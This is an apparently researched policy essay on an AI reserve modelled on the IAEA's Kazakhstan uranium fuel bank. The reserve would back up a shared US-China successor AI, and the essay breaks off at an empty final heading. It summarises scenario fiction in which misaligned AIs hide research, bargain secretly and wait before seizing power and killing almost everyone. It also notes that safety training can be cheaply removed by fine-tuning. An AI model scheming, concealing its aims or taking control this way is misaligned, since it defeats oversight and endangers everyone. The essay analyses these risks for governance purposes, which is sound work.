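# An internationally held reserve of AI capacity, modelled on the nuclear fuel bank

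## Why two rivals sharing one AI might want a reserve held by someone else

An internationally held reserve of AI capacity would be a stock of AI models, computing power or both that an outside body keeps switched off except in an emergency. The idea is based on the nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) holds uranium for countries that lose their normal fuel supply. The AI reserve would be used if a *shared successor* failed. This is a single AI system that two rival powers design together to serve both in place of their separate ones. In most writing on the subject, the rivals are the United States and China.

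No shared successor AI exists, and nobody appears to have published a full design for a reserve to back one up. The published material consists of fragments: forum posts, two works of scenario fiction, some plans for joint AI projects, and a proposal for locking AI models with encryption. Two powers that hand everything over to one AI have given up whatever they would need if it went wrong, and neither would want to discover that only the other had kept a backup.

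### Weights, compute and misalignment

Today's AI models are very large neural networks. Training adjusts a huge set of numbers, called *weights*, until the network predicts text well, and then until it follows instructions and completes tasks. Everything the model has learned is stored in the weights, so anyone with access to them can copy the model like any other file. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast of a race to superhuman AI, describes a leading model's weights as a multi-terabyte file that Chinese intelligence plans to steal.

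*Compute* means the specialised chips needed to train and run a model, along with their power and networking. Training is done once and takes a vast amount of computation: about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for OpenAI's GPT-4. Running a finished model means passing new inputs through its existing weights, and a single copy needs only a small fraction of the chips that trained it. A company with a large data centre can therefore run many copies at once. In the scenario *AI 2027*, one company has 300,000 copies of a single model doing research at 60 times human speed. Running a model requires both chips and weights, so an owner who has only the chips must train a new model first.

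An AI is *misaligned* if it pursues aims its builders did not intend. A developer can write down the goals and rules it wants a model to follow and train the model on them, but Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that developers "can't check to see whether or not it worked". They watch how the model behaves and guess at its aims. That was still roughly the position in July 2026, when Sheehan (2026) wrote in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that leading scientists in both countries do not know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful. Anyone who builds a shared successor with present methods has to allow for the possibility that it is misaligned.

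### Where the idea of a shared successor comes from

The idea began as a claim about AIs rather than governments. In *trade or merge?*, a post on the SL4 mailing list, an early forum for writing about superhuman AI, Dai (2008) compared two AIs that want to cooperate with two companies that want to do the same. The companies can trade, but then they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each side knows things the other does not. Or they can merge, which avoids some of these costs but adds "agency costs", the continuing expense of getting managers and staff to act in the owners' interest.

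AIs, Dai argued, could merge without the standing expense. They would build a third AI and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. If U₁ and U₂ are the two AIs' utility functions (rules that score outcomes by how much each AI wants them), the new AI would try to maximise a weighted average of them:

w·U₁ + (1 − w)·U₂

The parents would set the weight w, between 0 and 1, by bargaining. Each would then need to verify only that the new AI had the agreed goal as it was being built. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

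Sharing one AI appeals to rivals because they can negotiate w, the weight each side gets in it. A side that expects to do well in a war can demand a larger weight, and a side that expects to do badly can accept a smaller one. The weights then reflect the likely result of a war without the two sides having to fight it. The alternatives, a race or a war, look grim. *AI 2027* and similar scenarios describe the race. The forum post *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* warns that each country may sabotage the other's AI projects for fear of being dominated, and that the resulting standoff could escalate into a hot war. It calls this standoff "mutually assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

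Rivals have an alternative to sharing one AI. Axios reported in *First look* (2026) that a group of authors wants the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown" in which several companies in several countries scale up slowly. Each side would keep its own systems and could fall back on them. The need for a reserve arises when the rivals give up those systems to share one AI.

Replacing Dai's AIs with states raises two difficulties, the first of which is control. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a later forum post on merging, argues that a *corrigible* AI, one that lets a human shut it down or change it, seemingly could not merge with an AI that is not corrigible in the same way. Washington and Beijing would each presumably want an AI that its own officials can correct. They would have to agree on whose corrections the shared successor accepts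 before they could build it.

The other difficulty is that the party that needs assurance about the new AI may be unable to check it. Dai's AIs inspect the construction themselves, but governments facing systems far more capable than their own experts would have to rely on those systems to inspect it. This is how the race ending of *AI 2027* goes wrong.

In that story an American AI called Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart are both secretly misaligned. At one point China, three months behind and frightened, offers large concessions for a pause, and the Americans refuse because they are winning. By 2029 both countries are heavily armed with new weapons, and they finally make a deal. The two AIs propose that a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, should replace them both and serve America, China and everyone else. They also design its hardware together. Under international monitoring,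 each country replaces its old model with the new one on all its chips. But Consensus-1 embodies a bargain between the two misaligned AIs, so Dai's mechanism arguably works perfectly for them rather than for the two countries. Consensus-1 inherits the distorted values of both AIs and "has no rival". It waits until it is sure of winning, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone.

A second scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), describes a less bleak version. One aligned American AI and two misaligned ones design a Consensus-1 to enforce an arms-control treaty and, secretly, to divide outer space among the three of them. It has to run on most of the world's AI chips, so factories spend nearly a year making new chips that can run only Consensus-1, while governments switch off roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI compute. Even the three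 designers are "not entirely confident" that Consensus-1 has the goals they meant to give it.

Neither scenario is evidence that such a deal is likely. About 25 tabletop exercises informed *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the second scenario, found its sudden grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, but added that similar things happen quite often in such exercises. The scenarios are useful here because they are specific enough to show where a backup would have to fit.

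Actual diplomacy is far short of this. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents but made no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate so that AI stays under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary welcomed an understanding on military AI and insisted that American labs keep their lead. Washington also tightened its limits on chips for China that week. Sheehan judged in July that binding agreements "with real teeth" were probably not possible for now, and a shared successor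 would need stronger enforcement than any agreement now under discussion.

### Three ways to prepare for a bad successor

Suppose the rivals build their shared successor, retire their own systems, and later find that the successor is misaligned. Their options then depend on what they kept.

In an arrangement with no backup, both sides delete their old weights and turn their chips over to the successor, much as in *AI 2027*. The appeal is that neither side can walk out, because neither has an old system to go back to. However, each government would fear the successor failing, because both would then have to train a replacement from scratch, on chips that the failed system controls, or manage without advanced AI in economies that have come to depend on it.

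Each would also fear that the other had cheated. A multi-terabyte file fits on a few ordinary drives, and no inspector can prove that a copy does not exist somewhere. The worst outcome for either side is to delete its weights as agreed while its rival secretly keeps a copy. Both can foresee this, so even if they agreed to have no backups, each would probably keep one in secret.

**A backup kept by each state.** The rivals could instead admit to this and let each store its own old model with some chips to run it. Each would then have a fallback, but also a working means of defecting. In a small example from the second scenario, China's leading lab stops running a suspect model but keeps the weights "handy should they change their mind". In the same story, the misaligned AIs are ready to return to their plan for a takeover if the treaty collapses.

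Each side would fear that the other might restart its backup model first, though not necessarily to the same degree. In *AI 2027* the United States has about 70 per cent of the world's AI-relevant compute in late 2027, and China had about 12 per cent the year before. If the two backup models were equally good and each country could switch all its chips back, the United States could run nearly six times as many copies as China. (The shares are fictional and the calculation is only illustrative.) China would then be relying on a promise from the stronger party, and the United States would know this. Either side might also seek to revise the deal. The agreed weight w reflected how each side expected to fare in a fight, so a side that came to think its backup was the stronger would have grounds to ask for more.

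A worse problem is that a rival watching from outside cannot tell an honest restart from a dishonest one. A government will bring its old model back if it sincerely believes the successor has failed, but also if it has decided it can win. It is dangerous for the rival to wait to find out which reason applies.

With a third-party backup, the states deposit models, chips or both with a *custodian*, which holds the reserve and applies agreed rules for opening it. Neither rival can open the reserve alone, but both have something to fall back on if the successor fails. The custodian, rather than either government, decides whether it has failed, which removes some of the ambiguity about restarts. A state caught secretly running an old model could no longer claim that it had no other insurance.

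A reserve gives each rival less reason to keep private backups, but either could still keep them, because a custodian cannot delete copies it does not know about. The reserve also gives the rivals new worries. The custodian might favour the other side, refuse to open the reserve when it should, or open it on a false alarm. The country hosting the reserve might give in to pressure, or the other rival might seize the reserve.

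### What a reserve could and could not rescue

A reserve helps only with failures that people notice while they can still act. It would have done very little in the race ending of *AI 2027*, where Consensus-1 behaves well for months and most people conclude that the alignment problem has been solved, so nobody would have had a reason to open the reserve. A reserve holding Agent-5 would also have been the wrong backup, because Consensus-1 got its values from Agent-5 and one other system.

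The other ending of *AI 2027* describes a situation where a reserve could plausibly help. The company's staff catch a misaligned model, Agent-4, hiding its research from them. They shut it down and reboot older models, including Agent-3, to carry on the work. The next model, Safer-1, speeds up AI research only about 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but people can read its reasoning well enough to catch it plotting. Because one company owns both the failed model and the spare, no one has to ask whether the spare will be used against them, as two rival states immediately would.

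The published proposals closest to a reserve do not include a plan for storing a fallback and bringing it into service. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) sets out a US-led project modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The project centres on dividing up decision-making, with other countries having a real say over a small number of questions. Forethought describes most of the series as work in progress on a line of research it does not plan to pursue. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* comes closer to identifying a holder, since it proposes an international organisation to control compute. But that organisation would monitor and halt dangerous AI, and every participating country would hold similar powers of its own.

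Whether a third party's backup improves on the other two arrangements depends on two questions. The first is who could be trusted to hold it. Dai raised a similar question in 2008 when considering minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves to share a goal, with a trusted third party verifying the change. Once only two such groups are left, Dai asked, "who will act as the trusted third party?" Two states are somewhat better off because other countries and international bodies exist, though all of them are weaker than the two rivals.

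The reserve might still invite seizure. It would hold capable models and the chips to run them, and it would be built to work when the shared successor does not, so it would be worth most to whoever seized it first.

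## How the IAEA's uranium fuel bank works

The fuel bank in Kazakhstan is the best evidence of what governments will let a custodian do. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, owns the bank's low-enriched uranium (LEU), which can fuel power reactors but would need further enrichment for use in weapons. The uranium is stored at a metallurgical plant in the east of the country, and the store has been full since December 2019.

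### The bargain behind the bank

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that both reactors and uranium bombs depend on. Enrichment raises that share, usually with gas centrifuges, which spin a uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules move towards the wall. The gas near the centre, now very slightly richer in uranium-235, goes on to the next centrifuge in a long chain, according to GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors.

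Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons usually need 90 per cent or more, but the same equipment can make both (Yudin, 2010, *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*). Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), nearly all countries without nuclear weapons have promised not to acquire them. A country with its own enrichment plant can comply fully with the treaty and still be very close to having a bomb.

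Some countries want an enrichment plant because they want nuclear weapons, or at least the option of building them. Yudin also lists several non-military reasons. A government may distrust its foreign suppliers, hope to sell enriched uranium, or see enrichment as a matter of national prestige. A high price alone will not deter such a government, because fuel makes up only a few per cent of the cost of nuclear electricity. A country that has spent billions on a reactor may be willing to pay extra for fuel that nobody can cut off.

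The fuel bank is aimed at governments that worry about their uranium supply. If a government is confident that it can always get uranium, it has less reason to build an enrichment plant, which could also make weapons material. Rajaraman notes in *Despite qualms, fuel banks hold promise* that it takes about a dozen reactors to use up an enrichment plant's output, while most of the bank's likely customers need only one or two.

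### From Eisenhower's speech to a full store

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower asked governments to give some of their uranium to a new international agency. The agency would guard this "bank of fissionable material" and distribute it for peaceful uses, above all electricity in parts of the world that had little. His main aim was to spread nuclear power. The agency was founded in 1957 as the IAEA, but without the bank. Governments proposed several schemes for shared fuel plants in the 1970s, and Yudin blames their failure partly on Cold War tension and partly on a slowdown in reactor building.

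Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, revived the idea in 2003. By then the concern was to stop the spread of enrichment. He later set out three steps. Countries would first get a guaranteed supply of fuel. Then all new plants for enriching uranium, or for extracting plutonium from used fuel, would come under multilateral control. Finally, existing national plants would too. About a dozen proposals followed over the next four years, according to Rauf (2015), who coordinated the IAEA's work on the subject until 2012. The most ambitious would have put the whole industry under international supervision. The fuel bank belongs to ElBaradei's first step, which required the least of countries that already had plants.

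In September 2006 Sam Nunn, a former US senator who ran the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private organisation in Washington, offered the IAEA $50 million for a fuel bank. The money came from the investor Warren Buffett, an NTI adviser, on condition that member states contributed another $100 million and the agency approved the project. NTI's *The IAEA LEU Bank* (2017) recounts that Nunn had first suggested matching the gift one to one. Buffett wanted two to one, so that governments would have to show their support with money. He also set a two-year deadline, which he later extended three times, by a year each time.

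The United States pledged $49.54 million, the European Union up to €24.4 million, the United Arab Emirates $10 million and Norway $5 million. Kuwait's $10 million took the total past the target in March 2009. The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors approved the bank on 3 December 2010. It then took nine years to reach agreements with Kazakhstan, secure transit agreements with Russia and China, build the store, and buy the uranium.

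### What the store holds

The bank holds 90 tonnes of LEU in 60 steel cylinders. Jawerth reports in *Fully Stocked and Operational* that the French company Orano supplied 32 of the cylinders and Kazakhstan's Kazatomprom the other 28, in the largest purchase the IAEA had ever made. Donors initially pledged about $150 million, enough to set up the bank and run it until 2036. The uranium keeps for many years, but the agency has to recertify the cylinders at set intervals so that they can legally be transported.

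Ninety tonnes is enough to fill the core of one typical large reactor (1,000 megawatts of electrical output) or to refuel it three times, since operators replace only part of the core at each refuelling. By Rauf's count, the commercial market provides more than 380 such reloads a year, so the whole bank amounts to less than 1 per cent of a year's trade. The bank is deliberately small. It cannot undercut commercial sellers, and it suits a country with a single reactor, but it would be little use if a dozen countries lost their supply at once.

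A country that draws on the bank receives cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants work with, which it cannot load into a reactor. Harvey's *From Theory to Reality* explains that another plant must convert this to a solid, usually an oxide, and a manufacturer must then shape it for the particular reactor. Reactors also need different levels of enrichment, so before the purchase Rauf sketched a stock at three levels (4.95, 3.2 and 1.6 per cent) to serve as many designs as possible. The bank therefore insures against the loss of enrichment, the step that worries governments most, and customers must arrange the later steps elsewhere.

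### Who may draw on it

The IAEA sets five conditions for a sale. The first is that exceptional circumstances affecting the availability or transfer of uranium have disrupted the supply to a nuclear power plant. An earlier draft excluded disruptions with technical or commercial causes, which would have required the Director General to distinguish a political cut-off from a contract dispute. In *Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply*, Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the IAEA's inspections department, doubted that this was possible and pointed out that the agency does not know what is in the contracts. Disputes over them typically go to a panel of three arbitrators and can take months or years. The final wording requires less of a legal judgment, but the Director General still has to decide what counts as exceptional.

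The country must also be unable to get LEU on the commercial market, from another government or by any other means. This keeps the bank a last resort, which Rajaraman says disappointed some countries that may have hoped for cheap fuel. The Director General must also confirm that the country has no other source, and Goldschmidt wondered how anyone in that position could do so.

The other three conditions concern *safeguards*, the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In its most recent annual report, the agency must have concluded that the country has not diverted any declared nuclear material. Goldschmidt thought this too weak, because a country that had hidden some material could pass if everything it had declared was still in place. The Board of Governors must also not be considering any safeguards problem in that country. This rules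 out some of the cases that worried Goldschmidt, but only those that someone has brought to the Board.

Last, the country must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the kind the NPT requires of countries without nuclear weapons. The 2009 draft required safeguards only on uranium from the bank, so countries outside the treaty could have used the bank too. The Board tightened this requirement but did not require the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more authority to look for undeclared activities. Argentina, Brazil and Egypt were among the countries that had refused to sign one.

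The Director General decides whether a request meets these conditions and keeps the Board informed, so governments do not vote on each sale. Harvey considers this central to the assurance because countries know the rules in advance and a neutral official applies them. Politics can still affect decisions through the condition about the Board. Harvey answers that a majority of the Board's 35 governments could dismiss a spurious accusation, but a majority could also keep one open. Harvey also concedes that countries such as Iran may not regard the IAEA as neutral.

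The buyer must pay the full cost of restocking the bank, and the plant prepares the shipment only after the IAEA receives the money. One country's emergency therefore does not use up the protection for everyone else. In a worldwide shortage, however, the bank might have the money but be unable to buy more uranium.

The buyer also signs a supply agreement. Under the model text that Rauf describes, the buyer may use the uranium only to make fuel for the power plant that lost its supply, and must keep it there unless the IAEA agrees to another site. The buyer may not enrich it further or pass it on without the agency's consent, and may not use it for any military purpose. These restrictions also cover the plutonium that forms in the fuel as it burns and any material later produced from that plutonium. If the buyer breaks the agreement, the IAEA can report it to the UN Security Council. Rauf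 considers these terms stricter than any country's own export controls.

### The dispute over "flags"

Countries that mine or enrich uranium often attach legal conditions that stay with the material. People in the nuclear trade call these conditions "flags". One of them requires a buyer to get the original supplier's consent before passing the uranium to anyone else. Flags can also restrict how the uranium is used. According to GAO, the European company Urenco enriches uranium in New Mexico with European centrifuges, so the US government may not use the product for national security purposes.

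ElBaradei said in 2009 that the IAEA would buy only from sellers who attached no conditions that conflicted with the bank's purpose. Some supplier states then suggested that their usual rights should apply and that the agency should ask for their consent before it handed any of their uranium to a member state, but the IAEA's staff refused.

A supplier veto over the bank's uranium would have defeated the bank's purpose, which is to guarantee fuel to countries cut off for political reasons. Suppose a supplier cuts a country off over an unrelated political quarrel, and the country turns to the bank, which holds uranium from the same supplier. With a veto, the supplier could cut the country off again. The bank could buy from several suppliers, but they might be allies and object together, and a government deciding whether to build an enrichment plant would have to guess 30 years ahead which of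 them would object.

When the Board approved the bank, John Ritch, then head of the industry's trade association, said that nobody had explained why governments that refused fuel to a law-abiding country would then supply it through the IAEA (World Nuclear News, *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank*, 2010). This objection is strong against a bank that has to ask suppliers for uranium during an emergency, but much weaker against one that already owns it. Suppliers have no say over uranium they have sold unless the terms of the sale give them one.

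Those terms are not entirely clear. The model supply agreement makes the uranium subject to whatever the IAEA needs to do to meet its obligations to the countries of origin, which could be read as letting those countries impose conditions after all. Rauf cites a 2012 internal IAEA note with a narrower reading, under which any eligible country could have the uranium if the Director General approved. In 2015 Rauf was still urging suppliers not to insist on consent. The IAEA's account of the purchase gives the sellers and the routes, but not the conditions. Rivals who deposit their own models in an AI reserve will also want a say in who uses them later.

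### The right to enrich

The bank also nearly failed because developing countries opposed it. In June 2009 they blocked ElBaradei's request to the Board for permission to draw up a detailed plan. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Enthusiasm for Nuclear Fuel Bank Runs on Empty* (2009) quotes their complaint that such measures could endanger their "inalienable and sovereign right" to develop their own nuclear fuel cycle. India, which has never joined the NPT, reportedly led the opposition.

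The fear had some basis in a February 2004 speech by President George W. Bush. He proposed that exporters guarantee fuel only to countries that renounced enrichment, and that they refuse to sell the technology to any country without a working plant. Yudin traces much of the later mistrust to this speech and a few similar schemes. The NPT already divides the world into five countries that may have nuclear weapons and the rest, which may not. To many governments, a fuel guarantee on Bush's terms looked like a second such division. A South African minister warned of "another kind of cartel", in which a handful of companies would have the enrichment market to themselves. Some of these countries also had a financial reason to object, because they mine uranium and could earn more by enriching it before selling it.

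ElBaradei concluded that no mechanism that "smacks of inequality or dependency" would ever get started. The final terms follow that view closely. To be eligible, a country does not have to give up enrichment or promise anything about it. The IAEA's staff said so explicitly in January 2010 in answers to members' questions, and the Board repeated it when it approved the bank. The safeguards conditions require no treaty beyond those that NPT members already have to accept, and the bank takes no money from the agency's regular budget, to which all members contribute.

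The IAEA approved the fuel bank in December 2010, with 28 governments voting for it, none against, six abstaining and one absent. The US ambassador called it a "modest but important step" that would protect every state's right to peaceful nuclear energy, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *IAEA agrees on establishment of int'l nuclear fuel bank* (2010).

The concession considerably weakened the original bargain, because a country can now run its own enrichment plant and still be entitled to buy from the bank. Harvey argues that supporters lost little by this, since they wanted as many countries as possible to be comfortable relying on the market, and it made no sense to antagonise the countries they hoped to attract. That seems right for a country that mainly wants electricity, but the bank offers nothing that would change the mind of a country that wants enrichment for its own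 sake.

### The Russian, British and American versions

Three governments set up assurances of their own at about the same time. They differ most in who decides.

| Arrangement | What backs it | Who decides | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA bank, Kazakhstan | 90 tonnes of LEU | IAEA Director General | Donors set it up; the buyer pays to restock |
| Russian reserve, Angarsk | 120 tonnes of LEU | IAEA Director General | Russia sets it up; the buyer pays the market price |
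| British Nuclear Fuel Assurance | A promise of export licences, with no stock | IAEA Director General certifies the buyer; the supplier state issues the licence | Little or no cost beyond the normal contract |
| American Assured Fuel Supply | About 230 tonnes of LEU | US Secretary of Energy | The US government sets it up; the buyer pays a market-based price |

Russia's reserve opened in December 2010 at Angarsk in Siberia. The IAEA valued it at roughly $250 million, and Russia pays all the costs of keeping it. Russia owns the uranium until the IAEA's Director General requests some. It then hands over that uranium with the export licences, and the IAEA passes it straight to the buyer. On paper, Russia has in effect consented to these transfers in advance. But the cylinders are still in Siberia, and a Russian government that changed its mind could refuse to release them.

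Under the British scheme, which has no stockpile, a supplier state signs an agreement with the customer and the IAEA, promising not to interrupt enrichment services for political reasons. If the Director General certifies that the customer meets conditions much like the bank's, the supplier must grant the export licence. Harvey notes that no court could punish a supplier that broke its promise. The deterrent is the embarrassment of refusing a customer the IAEA had already declared in good standing. Even this mild arrangement drew eight abstentions, including those of Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, when the Board approved it in March 2011, according to AFP's *UN atomic watchdog approves nuclear fuel assurance proposal* (2011).

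The American reserve is the largest and gives its customers the least certainty. The US government set aside 17.4 tonnes of surplus highly enriched uranium and diluted it to about 290 tonnes of LEU, of which some 60 tonnes paid for the work. The rest is enough for about six reloads of a large reactor, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2011). A foreign buyer must go through an American company and show "good nonproliferation credentials", which the notice does not define. A committee of officials then advises the Secretary of Energy, and the State Department must agree to any sale for use abroad. A country that fears Washington will cut it off would gain very little from the reserve.

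### Has anyone used the bank?

The plant in Kazakhstan said that nobody had requested any uranium from the bank since it opened in December 2019, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, and no later request seems to have come to light.

No country has drawn on the bank, but this is weak evidence about whether it is useful. Insurance can be worth having even in years when nobody claims on it, and a useless bank would also go unused. The simplest explanation is that the uranium market works. Yudin observed in 2010 that the market already supplied fuel reliably, and therefore expected a bank to reduce the incentive to enrich only modestly.

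The market may be less dependable now. Four companies hold more than 99 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity, and one of them, a Russian company, holds about 40 per cent, according to figures in GAO's report. Since August 2024 the United States has banned imports of Russian LEU, with waivers possible until the end of 2027. The bank insures buyers against losing their supply, whereas in this case a buyer is refusing a seller. But the ban shows that governments will stop uranium trade that companies want to continue, which makes Ritch's doubt look somewhat weaker than it did in 2010.

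No country has asked the bank for uranium, so its rules are untested. No Director General has had to decide whether a disruption was exceptional or whether a country had tried every other seller, under pressure from an anxious government and perhaps an angry supplier. Only the transport has been tried. Orano's cylinders took more than four weeks to reach Kazakhstan, and the IAEA official in charge said the shipment gave the agency confidence in the route. A customer would also have to allow time for the uranium to be converted and made into fuel.

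A better measure of success would be the number of countries that decided against enrichment because the bank existed, but that is very hard to observe. The United Arab Emirates has ruled out enrichment and relies on the market, but it was one of the bank's donors and made the choice as part of its own nuclear policy. Iran continued enriching. In June 2026 negotiators were still discussing what to do with its uranium, and RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* reported that Kazakhstan, which hosts the bank, had come up as a possible custodian.

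In cases like Iran's, supporters fall back on the argument that the bank makes a national enrichment programme harder to justify. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, said that the bank should remove "the main excuse" for such a programme, whether or not the excuse was sincere. Yudin thought that international fuel arrangements would help to expose a country that wanted weapons, but would not stop it. A government that builds an enrichment plant for one or two reactors despite a guaranteed fuel supply has to find another explanation, though it can still cite prestige, commerce or the right to enrich, which the Board took care to protect.

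## Where uranium and AI differ as things to hold in reserve

The fuel bank's rules fit uranium, a heavy material that keeps for decades and that inspectors can count by the cylinder. A trained AI model has almost none of these properties, so a custodian that copied the rules would soon have problems. The emergency would also be different, because a failed successor model would affect everyone who relied on it.

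### Nuclear analogies in research on AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. Many consider an "IAEA for AI" that would set safety standards and check that countries follow them. Critics of the comparison object that AI is software with uses across the whole economy, that private companies develop it, that it changes faster than institutions can respond, and that governments do not agree on its dangers as they did on those of the atomic bomb after Hiroshima. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison is still useful, because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI also provides a lesson.

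Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defends a closer analogy, conceding that a trained model is intangible but pointing out that training one takes very expensive equipment and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could monitor training much as they monitor enrichment. The supply chain for AI chips is also narrower than the nuclear one. Each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, tries to control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. This is a good argument about preventing someone from training a dangerous model, but it helps a custodian much less, because the custodian's models are already trained.

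The fuel bank itself comes up less often, and for a different purpose. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) mentions it as one inspiration for a "Frontier AI Collaborative", an international partnership that would acquire or develop advanced AI and give its members access. Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies train models together and send the weights to licensed organisations in member countries, as an enrichment plant sends LEU to power stations. Belfield notes in a footnote that this resembles Eisenhower's proposed bank.

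Both schemes would distribute AI in normal times, and neither keeps a model switched off in case another system fails. Belfield's also leaves out China, on the grounds that a joint project with Washington is "neither feasible nor desirable" given the risk of espionage. Anyone designing a reserve for the United States and China therefore has to work out for themselves how far the fuel bank's example applies.

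### What the custodian would hold

**Copying.** A reactor uses up its uranium, and a cylinder can be in only one place at a time. Nuclear accounting depends on this. Inspectors take the stock at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they find at the end:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − removals − closing stock

The custodian of a uranium reserve can detect the theft of a cylinder by counting those that remain. If someone copies an AI model, the custodian still has the complete file, so a count would show nothing missing. The custodian would therefore have to control and record all access to the weights, whether by people or machines.

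Copying also makes a release permanent. The fuel bank can restock after a sale, but an AI custodian that hands over weights can never be sure of getting every copy back. To avoid this, the custodian could keep the weights, run the model on its own chips and let governments send it tasks.

Chips are more like uranium. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) gives the usual case for regulating AI through compute, because outsiders can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it. Hatz adds a caution from the literature that chips are harder to find than uranium because they are not radioactive. But a custodian that keeps the chips in its own building can count them, and can switch them off again after an emergency.

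Low-enriched uranium "does not deteriorate", according to the IAEA's *What is Low Enriched Uranium (LEU)*. A properly stored AI model does not deteriorate either, but it falls behind as newer ones appear. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that frontier models from a year earlier were already outdated. Belfield similarly says that chips are hard to stockpile because new generations overtake them within years or even months.

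Being out of date matters less for a reserve model than for a company's, because an old model that can keep essential services running does not have to beat a competitor. It does matter if the failed successor resists being replaced, or if a rival has secretly gone on developing its own AI.

The custodian would probably have to accept newer models from time to time, and each delivery would give someone a chance to slip in a sabotaged one. It is also unclear who would train the newer models once both rivals have given up their separate systems. If the shared successor trains them, they may inherit the fault the reserve is meant to insure against. The newest deposits could then be the least trustworthy, which is a reason to keep the old ones as well.

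**Danger in storage.** Someone who stole LEU from the bank would still need an enrichment plant to make a bomb, though most of the enrichment work would already be done. By the standard formula for enrichment effort, reaching 4.95 per cent uranium-235 takes about 70 per cent of the work of reaching 90 per cent (if the leftover uranium contains 0.3 per cent). The main protection against misuse of a stolen cylinder is that very few people have centrifuges.

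The equivalent barrier for a stolen model is the need for chips to run it. This would stop many criminals, but the thieves most likely to take a multi-terabyte model under guard are governments. The two rivals have more chips than anyone and could use the weights without further processing.

A custodian could store a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, as developers already train them to do, much as the fuel bank stores uranium at low enrichment. But this training can be undone. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues did so with *fine-tuning*, a short extra round of training that took as few as ten examples and cost less than $0.20. Inspectors can check that the fuel bank's customers keep their promise not to enrich the uranium further, but a similar promise not to retrain a model would be very hard to enforce against a government that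 had its own copy.

A model that never had dangerous abilities would be a better equivalent of LEU, since a thief could not give it those abilities so easily. But it might not be much use. Ho and colleagues warn that any system capable of protecting people against dangerous AI may itself pose an exceptional risk of misuse. So the custodian has to choose between a weak reserve and one that must be guarded like a weapon.

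### What the reserve would insure against

The fuel bank can be tiny and still be useful, because a country that loses one supplier can usually turn to another. A shared successor has no competitors, so the bank's requirement that a country first try every other source would exclude almost nobody, and the reserve would have to meet far more demand. The rivals could reduce that demand by keeping some ordinary AI systems in service alongside the successor, at least for jobs like running hospitals and power grids.

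Demand on an AI reserve would also arrive all at once. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 countries each have a 1 per cent chance per year of losing their uranium supply, for unrelated reasons. The chance that two or more lose it in the same year is about 1.7 per cent, so a stock big enough for one country will nearly always be enough. Now suppose that the 20 countries all rely on one AI system that has a 1 per cent chance per year of failing. The average is still 0.2 claims per year, but all 20 countries would claim at once, so a reserve big enough for one would be too small every time it was needed.

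This also undermines the bank's eligibility rules when they are applied to AI. The IAEA can refuse uranium to a country with a safeguards problem without giving anyone else an advantage. If an AI custodian refused one rival after the successor failed, the other would have the only working advanced AI, and perhaps a decisive military lead. The custodian would have to open the reserve to both rivals or to neither, even if one had behaved badly.

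The hardest difference to design around is that an AI failure may be invisible. A power company knows when its uranium has not arrived, so the IAEA only has to judge the circumstances and whether the country has alternatives. With a misaligned successor, the dispute would be over whether anything had gone wrong. The system might behave perfectly while it waited for an opportunity, as Consensus-1 does in *AI 2027*. A government benefiting from the successor would also have a motive to deny any problem.

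The custodian therefore could not just wait for an application, as the IAEA does, but would need its own way to examine the successor. Ho and colleagues suggest that their Collaborative could use its own AI to study the threats other systems are likely to pose and to identify failures in systems already in use. A custodian could use its stored models in the same way, but it would then regularly run models it was supposed to keep switched off, and each test would give the weights another chance to leak. A separate, weaker model might be safer for testing, though it could more easily miss what a strong system was hiding.

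### What carries over from the fuel bank

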